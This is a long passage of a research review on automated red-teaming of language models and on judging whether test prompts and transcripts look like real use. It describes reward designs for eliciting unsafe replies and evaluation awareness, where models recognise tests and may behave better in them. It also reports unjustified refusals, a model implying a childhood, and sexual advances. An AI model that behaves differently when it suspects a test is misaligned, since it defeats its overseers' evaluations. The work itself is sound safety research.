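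Fine-tuning on real prompts makes an investigator resemble a mixture of users, including hostile ones. This helps in security testing. A developer who wants to know what ordinary customers will encounter would first have to remove the attacks from the data, and might then find far fewer failures.

### Rewarding probable text directly

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, put the perplexity of the prompt into the reward. Their approach follows adaptive stress testing, a method from robotics and autonomous driving that looks for the failures a system is most likely to reach. The generator and the target take turns continuing a harmless Reddit conversation, and the generator tries to steer it so that the target writes something unsafe. The reward for a turn is

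α × U(target's text) + ζ × U(both texts) + γ × (log p(generator's text | conversation) / length)

where U is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The last term is γ times the negative mean surprisal of the generator's text, with the target model as the scorer. Because the score takes the conversation into account, a sentence that is fluent but out of place also gets a lower reward.

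At each turn, the generator writes two continuations, the target responds to both, and the one with the higher reward becomes the preferred example. Training covers three turns, so the comparisons form a small tree. The updated generator then writes the next batch. Hardy and colleagues train with identity preference optimization (IPO), which resembles DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the two texts instead of widening it without limit. The gap measures how much training has favored one text over the other, relative to the reference model, and they set it to 50 on the log scale. A gap that large lets the generator move far from the reference model, so the perplexity term is probably the main thing keeping the text ordinary.

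A single parameter, γ, controls the trade-off. Hardy and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 and found that higher values gave more probable prompts (lower perplexity) but less unsafe text. They publish detailed figures comparing γ = 0.25 with an untuned Llama-3.1 8B. The table converts their mean log-perplexities to ordinary perplexity.

| Source of the prompts | Perplexity | Unsafe replies from the target |
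|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text | 34 | 7.4% |
| Untuned model | 21 | 2.6% |
| AdvPrompter (a generator trained on its own successes) | 83 | 5.7% |
| Hostile prompts written by people | 72 | 3.0% |

ASTPrompter elicited unsafe text about five times as often as the next best method. Perplexity nearly doubled compared with the untuned model, though Hardy and colleagues describe the change as almost none.

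They also found that, within each method, prompts with lower perplexity succeeded more often. This is compatible with the frontier, which compares generators with different goals rather than prompts from a single generator. A generator may succeed more often with its lower-perplexity prompts and still produce less natural text when it is trained for a higher success rate. The result within each method therefore doesn't imply that a stronger perplexity term would raise the success rate.

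Tests with other models suggest that the generator's text mattered more than the choice of target. A generator based on Mistral-7B had average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76 on four targets, while one based on TinyLlama scored between 0.06 and 0.07 on the same four. These targets had no chat training and only continued the text they were given, and the reward's second term favors unsafe text from the generator itself. If such a target continues an ugly conversation in the same tone, we learn little about how a chat assistant would treat its users.

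The results come from a single training run per model. For Llama-3.1 8B against itself, the average unsafety score is 0.43 in one of the paper's tables and 0.23 in another, possibly because the settings differed. The token searches make the direction of the trade-off plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

The human-written prompts had more than three times the perplexity of the untuned model's text. Hardy and colleagues distinguish fluency from likelihood partly for this reason. A very high γ would therefore move the generator away from how people write.

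### Two earlier objectives

Two methods from 2024 had already combined a reward for harmful replies with a term for closeness to a reference model. Curiosity-driven red-teaming, by Hong and colleagues, trained a generator with reinforcement learning. Its objective subtracts a multiple β of the divergence from a reference model and adds a multiple η of the entropy, along with bonuses for prompts unlike earlier ones. Without those bonuses, the best generator would write prompts in proportion to

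p_ref(x)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(reward / (β+η))

If the two weights are equal, only the square root of the reference probability counts. A prompt that is 10,000 times less probable than another is then penalized by a factor of only 100, which a moderately higher reward can outweigh. The novelty bonuses push the generator further from familiar prompts. The method was developed because generators kept finding the same few attacks, and it increases variety partly by weakening the term that keeps prompts ordinary.

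Lee and colleagues used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a training method whose goal is to sample each prompt in proportion to its reward instead of finding the single best one. Their reward is a product of the form

p_ref(x)^a × exp(b × toxicity of the replies)

so a prompt has to do reasonably well on both factors, and the generator should still cover many different prompts. With a = 1, the reference probability counts in full, as it does in Li and colleagues' posterior. In a second stage, they fine-tuned the generator on successful prompts collected in the first, which made the outcome less dependent on the exact choice of a and b.

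Both methods reward harmful replies in general, whereas Li and colleagues' investigator is given a particular response or description to target. All three measure naturalness as the prompt's probability under a language model, and the exponent on that probability sets how much weight naturalness gets.

### Realistic prompts at Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab where several of Li's coauthors work, returned to the problem in its 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. According to a summary on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's page about partner organizations, Transluce used reinforcement learning to train agents to write "realistic natural-language prompts" that elicit specified behaviors from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Transluce found harmful replies to ordinary-seeming prompts. The summary doesn't define "realistic" or describe how the training enforced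 it.

It says more about the reward. When a behavior is very rare, sampled replies almost never show it, and the search gets no guidance. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher explains that the team samples replies from a separate proposal model and uses them to compute a lower bound on how often the target shows the behavior. They call it the propensity bound. Bounds of this kind usually have the form

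log E_p[s(y)] ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y)]

where p is the target model, q the proposal model, and s(y) a score for how well the reply fits the behavior. The proposal model can produce relevant replies every time, and the target's probability for them shows whether one prompt is closer to eliciting the behavior than another.

A smoother reward may also help keep prompts natural. A search that counts only observed failures has to find prompts strong enough to produce one, and these are often contrived. With the bound, the search can start from an ordinary prompt that very rarely causes the behavior and improve it in small steps. Each step can still add details that no user would have included, so the agent needs another constraint to keep the final prompt realistic.

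*WeirdChat*, a later work from Transluce (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), collects more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior that a single user message can trigger across six open-weight models. The researchers searched by evolving prompts toward a behavior and by generating and testing prompts in large numbers. One message asks an ordinary question about the best cleaner for grout, but it also dwells on being on hands and knees and getting dirty, and the model makes a sexual advance. The search may have kept those details because they helped trigger the behavior. In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English prompt in Russian. That prompt has tagged sections and bullet points, so it looks more like a software template than something a person typed.

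Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into patterns and resampled the replies to estimate how often each behavior occurs. Some behaviors appear in 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them. Their announcement describes a detailed procedure for checking the replies, in which humans corrected the judge's instructions over several rounds. It describes no comparable check on whether users would send the prompts.

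## Searching over kinds of request or sampled inputs

Under penalties, limits and trained generators, the search can still improve its score by changing a prompt's wording. An investigator can instead restrict what the search may choose. One option is to search over descriptions of requests and have a model that imitates users write the prompts. Another is to let the search choose only among texts sampled from such a model, and to count the choices.

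### Categories of query

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of query that lead a model to break a rule about its character, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A category describes a kind of request in one or more sentences, which they call attributes. For example, "The query is in English. The query asks about dogs." covers both a question about a Great Dane's weight and one about a neighbor's barking dogs.

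The method needs two models of what users send. Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets, 51% of them from WildChat and 34% from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each query with ten attributes, such as its content, style, tone and format. The researchers divided these into groups of one, two, three and four attributes and treated each group as a category, so every query had four categories of different breadth. To make each model, they fine-tuned a base model (a language model without assistant training). The category generator writes categories about as often as they occur in the data, and the query generator writes a query that fits a given category.

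To score a category c, the query generator writes k = 16 queries and the target model answers each one. A reward model then rates how badly each answer y to a query x breaks the rule. The category's score is the mean of these rewards:

R(c) = (1/k) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ)

A search for high scores will often find queries that simply ask for the bad behavior. Rahn and colleagues therefore trained a filter model f to rate how innocent a query is, and defined a filtered reward:

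filtered reward = r(x, y) if f(x) ≥ τ, otherwise r_min

Here τ is a threshold and r_min is a low fixed value. If all 16 queries in a category would earn a reward of 5, but four ask openly for the violation and r_min is −10, the category's score falls from 5 to 1.25. Like a perplexity limit, the filter has a fixed threshold, but it measures how explicitly a query asks for bad behavior, not whether users would send it.

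### Two ways to search the categories

Category-level reinforcement learning (CRL) trains the category generator to write categories with high scores. At each step, the generator writes eight pairs of categories. The query generator writes 16 queries for each category, and the target model answers all 256. The algorithm then compares each category with its partner. If one scores 6 and the other 2, the first has an advantage of +4 and the second an advantage of −4. The weights of the category generator move in the direction

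A(c) × ∇ log p(c)

where A(c) is the advantage and p(c) is the probability of writing the category. The better category of each pair becomes more probable and the worse one less so. The experiments allowed 102,400 queries to the target model, enough for 400 such steps. During training, CRL uses the highest of the 16 rewards instead of their mean, because Rahn and colleagues found that this led to categories with higher means.

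Query-category iteration (QCI) does not train a model during the search. It begins with queries from random categories and keeps a pool of the five query-response pairs with the highest rewards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes five attributes that these queries share, which together form a new category. QCI then generates 240 more queries: 40 from new random categories, and 40 each from subsets of one, two, three, four and all five attributes. Any query that earns a higher reward than one in the pool replaces it, and Claude writes a new category from the updated pool.

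The subsets show which attributes matter. If queries in Chinese that ask for a timeline earn high rewards without the other three attributes, they enter the pool, and Claude is less likely to list the other three again. Each search converges quickly near its starting point, so Rahn and colleagues run 15 in parallel and report the best category.

### Why the wording stays ordinary

Both algorithms leave the query generator unchanged. If a query succeeds because of an odd spelling, CRL makes its category more probable, but the generator is no more likely to repeat the spelling. Li and colleagues' investigator, by contrast, learns to write the exact prompts that succeeded. In QCI, successful queries enter the pool, but only Claude's short general description of them affects the next category, and that category is scored on new queries.

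This protection is incomplete because a category is also text and can specify wording. In an unfiltered search for abusive replies from GPT-4.1 Mini, CRL found a category with more than ten attributes, including one that specified the query's last word. The resulting queries told the model to insult the user in Spanish. Rahn and colleagues report that CRL often adds attributes to categories as the reward rises, and that the queries become more similar late in a run.

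The category score favors such narrow categories because it measures only how badly the model behaves within them, with no penalty for rarity. If each added attribute kept a tenth of the remaining queries, a category with five attributes would contain 1 in 100,000 queries and one with ten would contain 1 in 10 billion. The query generator was also trained on categories with at most four attributes, so its behavior with ten is less certain. QCI allows at most five attributes, which keeps its categories broader, but its scores are usually lower than CRL's.

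The category generator can drift from the data. Rahn and colleagues trained it without a divergence penalty because the penalty made training unstable. They rely on the query generator to keep the categories coherent, since a category earns a reward only through the queries written for it. Yet one published category for Llama-3.1-8B repeats nearly the same sentence about social attitudes in the early 20th century five times, which would be a strange description of any real query.

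### What the searches found

Rahn and colleagues used 12 rules derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published principles for its models. They tested seven target models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The baseline draws random categories from the category generator, which they liken to simulating a deployment. At 16 queries per category, it can try 6,400 categories with 102,400 queries. The table gives the mean score of the best category found for GPT-4.1 Mini, averaged over three runs.

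| Rule against | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Abuse | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

CRL and QCI both beat random sampling on all 12 rules for Llama and on the four rules tested for each of three other models. CRL scored higher than QCI on 11 of the 12 rules for Llama, but QCI found good categories with fewer queries.

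These numbers are reward-model scores, not success rates, and only differences between them are meaningful. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the reward model predicts that a judge would call it the worse violation about 88% of the time. Each rule has its own reward model, so the 10.9 for AI supremacy doesn't mean GPT-4.1 Mini breaks that rule more often than the rule against illegal activity.

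The comparison also used the reward without the filter, so queries that asked for the violation received full credit. The results show that the algorithms search efficiently, but not how much of their advantage would remain if such queries were excluded. For queries that don't ask for the violation, the evidence is a set of examples from filtered searches.

In one of them, the category covers short, casually worded requests in Chinese for an essay of a stated length about the Spring Festival. Claude Sonnet 4 often responded with fond memories of its childhood in China and its mother's preparations for the holiday, which broke the rule that an assistant should not imply it has a life history. Rahn and colleagues removed the attributes one at a time and used a judge model to measure how often the behavior occurred. The rate fell as the category became broader.

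People plausibly send such requests, but the violation is debatable. A casual holiday essay often has a first-person narrator, and a student who asks for one may want that. The category is good evidence that Claude writes in the voice of a Chinese adult when users ask for these essays, but weaker evidence that Claude would claim a childhood if someone asked about its past.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, use a simpler search called SURF. Each attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the best prompts that have it, so an attribute shared by prompts scoring 80 and 60 gets a weight of 140. SURF samples up to five attributes according to these weights, and a language model writes a prompt that satisfies all of them. A judge instructed to prefer realistic queries then scores the target's reply from 0 to 100.

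Searches for unjustified refusals succeeded on all 75 final prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but on only 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a related finding, Haiku 4.5 failed on a prompt with no unusual wording. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", it said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether the failures depended on the prompts' exact wording. They took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times, and sampled 100 replies to every rewording. Failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, only marginally lower than with the original wording. This is good evidence that the behaviors persist when the phrasing changes slightly.

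However, SURF's attributes come from prompts in Tülu 3's public training data rather than a log of real use. A combination of attributes from different prompts can also describe a request that nobody makes, even if each attribute is common. Neither study estimates what share of real queries its findings cover.

### Counting the choices behind an input

In *Project*, a short research proposal from April 2025, Anthropic researcher Fabien Roger measures how much selection went into finding an input. He wants the search to succeed only if ordinary users would have triggered a similarly bad failure in deployment. He argues that neither an input's realistic appearance nor its high probability can ensure this.

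Roger's example is a record of an AI agent's actions with many timestamps, each precise to the millisecond. If the last three digits of a timestamp are random, they have 1,000 possible values, so ten timestamps allow 10^30 versions of the record that look equally realistic. A search could try different digits until one combination made the model misbehave, and a judge who read the record would see nothing wrong. Roger suspects such combinations may exist, since small, carefully chosen changes to an image can mislead image classifiers.

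A high probability is also the wrong requirement, because real inputs contain timestamps too, which makes every one of them very improbable. Even short prompts are improbable. When Roger showed the base model davinci-002 several prompts from AdvBench, it gave another AdvBench prompt a probability of around 2^-30. In a deployment with a million such prompts, we would expect a particular one to appear about 0.001 times, yet the prompts that do appear are just as improbable. We therefore can't tell from a prompt's probability whether someone searched through a billion alternatives to find it or drew it at random.

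Roger proposes training a simulator, SIM, to imitate benign users' inputs. When a language model samples text, its random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same text. If a service will receive n inputs, the investigator may search only the texts that SIM produces from n seeds, which together simulate a deployment. If SIM is accurate, the search can find a bad input about as often as a real deployment would contain one.

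Testing seeds without selecting among them resembles what Williams and colleagues do with real conversations. But finding very rare behaviors this way would require almost as many inputs as the deployment receives.

Roger splits the seed to reduce the number of texts the investigator has to examine. For a deployment of 2^30 inputs (about a billion), one seed with 2^15 (32,768) possible values determines the first half of the text, and another determines the second half. The two seeds still give 2^30 combinations, but the investigator can read all 32,768 openings, choose the most promising one, and test its 32,768 continuations, about 65,000 texts in total. Splitting the seed only helps if the opening gives some sign of what will follow.

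In the general version, SIM writes most of the text, and the investigator switches to a new seed at the several points where the text is going in an unhelpful direction. Suppose the investigator makes 12 choices, each among eight options. Each choice uses 3 bits, so the 12 choices use 36 bits and could have produced 2^36 different texts. If one of those texts makes the model misbehave, and a deployment has 2^30 inputs, such an input should occur about once in 2^6, or 64, deployments. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single success, and it leaves out the bits needed to record where the choices were made.

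If the investigator can place the 12 choices anywhere in a 200-token text, there are about 2^62 possible placements. Specifying both the placement and the choices then takes about 98 bits.

| Selection | Bits | Expected occurrences among 2^30 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 choices among 8 options, at fixed points | 30 | 1 |
| 12 choices among 8 options, at fixed points | 36 | 1/64 |
| 12 choices among 8 options, anywhere in 200 tokens | 98 | 2^-68 |
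| 20 tokens, each chosen freely from 32,000 | 299 | 2^-269 |

Roger suggests writing each seed and each gap between choices in binary, putting a 2 between the numbers, and reading the result in base 3. For the 12 choices in a 200-token text, this would take roughly 160 bits. He considers the exact encoding unimportant, which is reasonable when comparing two searches under the same rules. But an investigator who wants to forecast a deployment can't treat 36, 98 and 160 bits as interchangeable. Allowing choices only at fixed intervals would avoid most of the problem.

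Counting choices also handles the timestamps. If the investigator lets SIM generate them, they add nothing to the count, however improbable they are. Choosing the last three digits of one timestamp adds about 10 bits, so doing this for three timestamps adds about 30 bits, which is all that a deployment of 2^30 inputs allows.

The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used for replies also works for inputs, with similar weighting. If the search made an input 2^36 times as likely, a failure on that input counts as 2^-36 of a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with introducing importance sampling over inputs for language models in 2025. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction as future work for their deployment simulations.

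Roger's document reports no experiments, and no published test of the method seems to have followed. Roger suggests a contest in which people look for the least selected input that causes a given behavior, with tree search as one automated baseline, and predicts that people would do much better than language models. Roger also expects repeatable sampling to be hard to run efficiently. For conversations, SIM would write the user's turns and the target model its own, but a simulator that also has to imitate tools and files is harder to train. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) later measured realism by whether a judge can tell a test transcript from a real one.

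### When the simulator is wrong

Roger assumes that SIM matches the distribution of real inputs perfectly, which he calls "somewhat unrealistic." Small errors can compound across choices. Suppose SIM gives the chosen option twice its probability among real inputs at each of the 12 choices. The finished text would then be 2^12, or 4,096, times rarer than estimated, occurring about once in 262,000 deployments instead of once in 64.

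A search is likely to make such errors matter more, because the text that SIM produces too often also takes the fewest bits to select. Anthropic's auditor wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real users did. If SIM overproduced the word by the same factor and the word helped elicit a behavior, the count would be about 8 bits too low. Abstractive red-teaming has the same weakness, since a category can score well because the query generator writes something that users don't.

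A simulator can also make the opposite error and leave out kinds of messages that real users send. If it never writes like the furniture shop's customer with the wrong screws, the search can't find failures that depend on messages like that, and neither a category score nor a count of bits would show that those messages are missing.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in 24 simulators. They gave each simulator the goals of real WildChat users and had it talk to an assistant. A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster.

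| Comparison with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Closest simulator | 0.246 | 0.411 |

The closest simulators were about 9 and 20 times as far from real users as real users were from each other. The simulator that scored 0.411 had also trained on WildChat, so its true gap may be larger. Most simulators left out common behaviors and overproduced rare ones to a similar degree. They imitated requests and background information fairly well, but did worse on communication style and conversational moves. Categories defined by topic may therefore be more reliable than those defined by tone.

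Even these results may overstate how well the simulators perform. Each simulator received its goal from a real conversation, so the study didn't test whether simulators would choose the right goals themselves, which SIM and the category generator have to do.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing 31 simulators with 451 human participants, rather than with logs, on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and the assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. A search using such a simulator would probably miss failures that begin when a customer loses patience.

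Training a generator on real user messages makes its prompts more realistic, but perhaps only for services similar to the one the messages came from. *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes generators that, like Rahn and colleagues' query generator, learn to turn a description into a user prompt. Their WildChat-style prompts were much harder to tell from real ones than an ordinary chat model's were. When the researchers used descriptions of 45 prompts that one author had written to a coding agent, every generator's prompts were less realistic and matched the descriptions less well.

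Using real conversations avoids the simulator's errors, but one service's users still differ from another's. Williams and colleagues predicted how often OpenAI's models would misbehave, once from recent ChatGPT conversations and once from WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 with the recent data and 2.44 with WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of tool-related misbehavior as for the other kinds.

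About half of the queries behind Rahn and colleagues' generators come from WildChat, so the factor of 2.44 is somewhat reassuring for ordinary chat. But Williams and colleagues averaged across 100,000 conversations per model, and errors in different parts of the data can partly cancel out. A search instead reports the one category or input where it found the worst behavior, and the data may be far less accurate there than on average.

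A developer can check a category against the service's own logs. If the category covers 1 in 100,000 queries, a log of 10 million will contain about 100 of them. The developer can count these queries and run the target model on them, using real messages in place of both generators. This check doesn't work for an input found with Roger's method, because its exact text will almost certainly not be in the logs. The developer can only test SIM as a whole, for instance by checking whether real messages have a much higher surprisal under SIM than its own samples do. For the Spring Festival essays, a count would show how common such requests are on a particular service, and for the furniture shop it would probably be zero.

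## Measuring whether an input looks like real use

Logs can show how often users send a kind of request, but they help little with the long conversations that an auditor stages with invented files and tools. Researchers usually assess these conversations by whether they look real. This is weaker evidence of real use than a count of requests, because a conversation, such as one where a furniture shop requests a sonnet about a heron, can look entirely real even if almost no user has one like it.

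Looking real also matters because a target model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would with a real user. Even a test built around a common request would then say little about deployment. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They use four measures of how real a test looks:

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | One message or transcript, read by a person | A rating of how real it looks |
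| Absolute score | One transcript, read by a judge model | A number, often from 0 to 10 |
| Spoken suspicion | The target's replies and any visible reasoning | How often the target mentions that it may be in a test |
| Realism win rate | Pairs of one test transcript and one real transcript, read by a judge model | The share of pairs in which the judge takes the test transcript for the real one |

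### Human ratings

People who know a service's users are well placed to judge whether one of those users could have written a message, but they read one message at a time and miss patterns that only appear across many messages, such as the Petri auditor's overuse of "curious". People may also overlook details that a model notices, so the target model may recognize a test that a human reader accepts as real.

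Reading long transcripts takes so much time that researchers collect few human ratings. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), one author read 65 test transcripts and rated how openly the target had voiced suspicion, skipping another seven in languages they couldn't assess. The author didn't rate how realistic the transcripts looked. The paper's realism win rates come from model judgments that nobody has checked against human ones.

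### Absolute scores

A judge model can read far more transcripts than a person can. Kissane and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly a real user with a genuine task). Its scores clustered near the two ends of the scale, but it gave scores near 0 to some real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A low score for a test transcript therefore means little until the researcher knows how often real transcripts get one. If a judge labels 80% of an auditor's transcripts as tests, but also 50% of real ones, most of the labels it gives the auditor's transcripts may come from a general tendency to label transcripts as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognize tests, includes 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, so it can measure how often models mistake real transcripts for tests. It generates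 new test transcripts for each model it examines, because a model might judge another model's replies differently from its own.

Researchers can also ask the target model whether an input looks like real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked models after a conversation whether it had been a test. On ordinary coding tasks, the models said yes about as often for real sessions as for staged ones.

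### Spoken suspicion

The target sometimes writes in its reply or reasoning that it may be in a test. Souly and colleagues staged scenarios in which a model could sabotage AI safety research. When the models reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so they may have missed some cases.

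If the auditor rolls the conversation back after the target voices suspicion, the final version may show no suspicion. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate figures for the final version, for any version, and for the average across versions.

A target can recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations. In every model, the classifiers separated test prompts from WildChat prompts better than chance, although the models rarely voiced suspicion. The classifiers may have relied partly on differences in subject matter, so this doesn't prove that the models recognized the tests.

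*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a more direct approach. Researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function handles) to its Python code in tests but not in deployment. A reply that contains type hints but doesn't mention a test then suggests that the model recognized the test without saying so. The paper also cites conflicting results on whether a model's behavior changes when its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. In one study, adding or removing such remarks changed how often the model took covert actions. In another, on open-weight models, adding or removing them had at most a small effect on the answers.

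Model responses sometimes express suspicion of a test in real use too. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real WildChat users, about 1% of the responses mentioned a possible test. A realistic test should therefore produce suspicion at about the same rate as real use, and that rate may be above zero. Williams and colleagues found similar rates in their simulated deployment and in ChatGPT's real traffic.

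Counting spoken suspicion usually requires a judge model, and some judges are much better at it than others. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared several judges' scores with human ratings. Claude Opus 5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ratings when it scored only suspicion, and 0.76 when it scored about forty properties at once. GPT-5.4's correlations were 0.25 and 0.16. The comparison included only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so it doesn't account for suspicion that every judge missed. The human rater also saw the judges' explanations, which may have increased the agreement.

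### What a win rate of 50% means

Souly and colleagues also showed models two transcripts at once and asked which one came from a test. Kissane and colleagues turned this comparison into the realism win rate. They pair a test transcript with each real transcript in a set and count how often the judge picks the test transcript as more realistic.

Suppose that a judge can't tell the two apart but has a habit of picking whichever transcript comes second, with probability b. If the test transcript comes second in half the pairs, then

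win rate = ½ × b + ½ × (1 − b) = ½

regardless of b. A judge that can't tell test transcripts from real ones will therefore average 50% on balanced pairs. If the test transcript always came second, the win rate would be b, which could be 80% for a judge that was only following its habit.

A judge can reliably detect a difference between test and real transcripts and still produce a 50% win rate. If a test transcript beats all ten harmful conversations in a set and loses to all ten coding sessions, its win rate is 50%, even though the judge's choices were predictable. A rate far above 50% means the judge detects a difference but draws the wrong conclusion from it. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, Haiku 4.5 picked ordinary Petri transcripts over real ones 66% of the time.

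With 25 independent comparisons, a test transcript that the judge can't distinguish from real ones could easily have a win rate from 30% to 70% by chance. Researchers therefore need to average over many test transcripts.

### How well the win rate held up

Kissane and colleagues compared the win rate with absolute scores and spoken suspicion. By all three measures, an auditor's transcripts became more realistic when it had real system prompts, tools and code to work with. This agreement is encouraging, but Sonnet 4.5 was the judge for all three, so the measures may share its errors.

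The win rate varied more smoothly across transcripts than the absolute scores did. This helps a researcher making small improvements, because a slightly better transcript can win a few more pairs while its absolute score stays at 1. But some of the smoothness comes from averaging. A win rate based on 25 yes-or-no verdicts can take 26 values even if the judge is completely confident in each verdict, so smoothness alone doesn't show that the measure is more accurate.

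In the most informative check, Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts only with other real transcripts. It rated Claude Code sessions the most realistic, harmful WildChat conversations the least, and WildChat conversations from people in unusual or vulnerable situations in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

A win rate of 50% is the wrong goal when the test and the real transcripts differ in content. Suppose that real harmful conversations win only 20% of their pairs against ordinary ones. A perfect imitation of a harmful conversation would also win 20%, so a researcher who changed the test to reach 50% would only be compensating for a flaw in the judge.

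The judge's stated reasons can help separate real flaws from this bias. In *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a judge often cited harmful content or a neat narrative arc when it correctly identified staged conversations. When it mistook a real conversation for a staged one, it still cited harmful content but rarely the narrative arc. A neat arc is therefore better evidence of staging than harmful content.

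### Position bias

In a 2026 project mentored by Santiago Aranguri of the AI company Goodfire, Achu Menon tested how much the order of the transcripts affects the win rate. Petri produced ten test transcripts. In five, a coding model learned that an update would shut it down, and in the other five it learned that a system was monitoring its actions. Using Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as judges, Menon compared each test transcript with each of ten technical conversations from WildChat three times in each order, for 300 comparisons per scenario.

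| Judge | Gain from placing the test transcript second | Win rate implied by absolute scores | Win rate in balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 to 43 points | 0% | 28% to 45% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7 to 9 points | 0% | 4.4% to 7% |

Both judges favored the second transcript. In the scenario where Sonnet 4.5's balanced win rate was 45%, the test transcripts must have won at least 60% of pairs when they came second and at most 30% when they came first. A researcher who used only one order could have concluded that the test transcripts looked more realistic than real ones, or that they were fairly easy to detect. Sonnet 4.5's explanations also changed with the order. It wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but described it as genuine research work when it came second.

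For the absolute scores, the same judges rated each transcript three times on a scale from 0 to 10. Menon averaged the ratings and predicted that the transcript with the higher average would win each pair. No test transcript had a higher average than any real one, so the predicted win rate for test transcripts was 0%. In the actual pairs, Sonnet 4.5 picked the test transcript far more often than predicted, even when the order was balanced.

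It isn't clear which result is closer to the truth. Averages hide variation between ratings, so a small but consistent gap would also predict 0%, but Menon reports that the gap was large. The judges may have found it harder to examine two long transcripts with the same limited reasoning, but the study didn't test this. A target in a real test also sees only one conversation, which favors the absolute score, although nobody asks the target to rate it.

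Menon lists four limits: both judges came from Anthropic, the tests covered only two kinds of scenario, one pair of models generated all the test transcripts, and there were only ten real transcripts. The 300 comparisons also reuse the same five test transcripts, so they are less informative than 300 independent comparisons. Menon simplified Kissane and colleagues' judge prompt, so the size of the bias may differ with the original wording. The bias did recur with Sonnet 4.5 on test transcripts generated with Kissane and colleagues' real deployment resources.

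Position may also help explain some contradictory verdicts in Ahlqvist and colleagues' results. They compared two ways of staging the same coding tasks, A and B. On average, A beat real sessions slightly less often than B did (13.6% against 15.8%), but it won 59.2% of direct comparisons with B. Averages like these can arise even if the judge ranks the three transcripts for each task consistently. Suppose it ranks B first, the real session second and A last on one task in five, and the real session first, A second and B last on the other four. B then beats the real session 20% of the time and A never does, yet A wins 80% of direct comparisons with B.

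No consistent ranking, however, can produce a contradiction within a single task. The researchers found such a contradiction in 13 of 250 cases, where A beat B both times even though A lost to the real session twice and B lost to it only once. They suggest that different transcripts may be realistic in different ways. But in all 13 cases, the verdict between B and the real session reversed when their order changed, so position bias or chance could have produced some of the contradictions.

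### Choosing the real transcripts

A win rate also depends on the real transcripts in the comparison. Kissane and colleagues used two sets. The first was 25 Claude Code sessions from one researcher. These were low-stakes tasks, so a judge could often find the test by picking the more dangerous situation. The second combined ten coding sessions with ten harmful and ten vulnerable WildChat conversations. Both sets are small and cover little of what users do.

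Souly and colleagues controlled for the task by summarizing real coding sessions from their institute and having an auditor restage the same tasks. The best model they tested identified the staged session in 62% of pairs (a win rate of 38%), and most did worse than chance. But the models still recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by features of the environment, such as implausible tool results.

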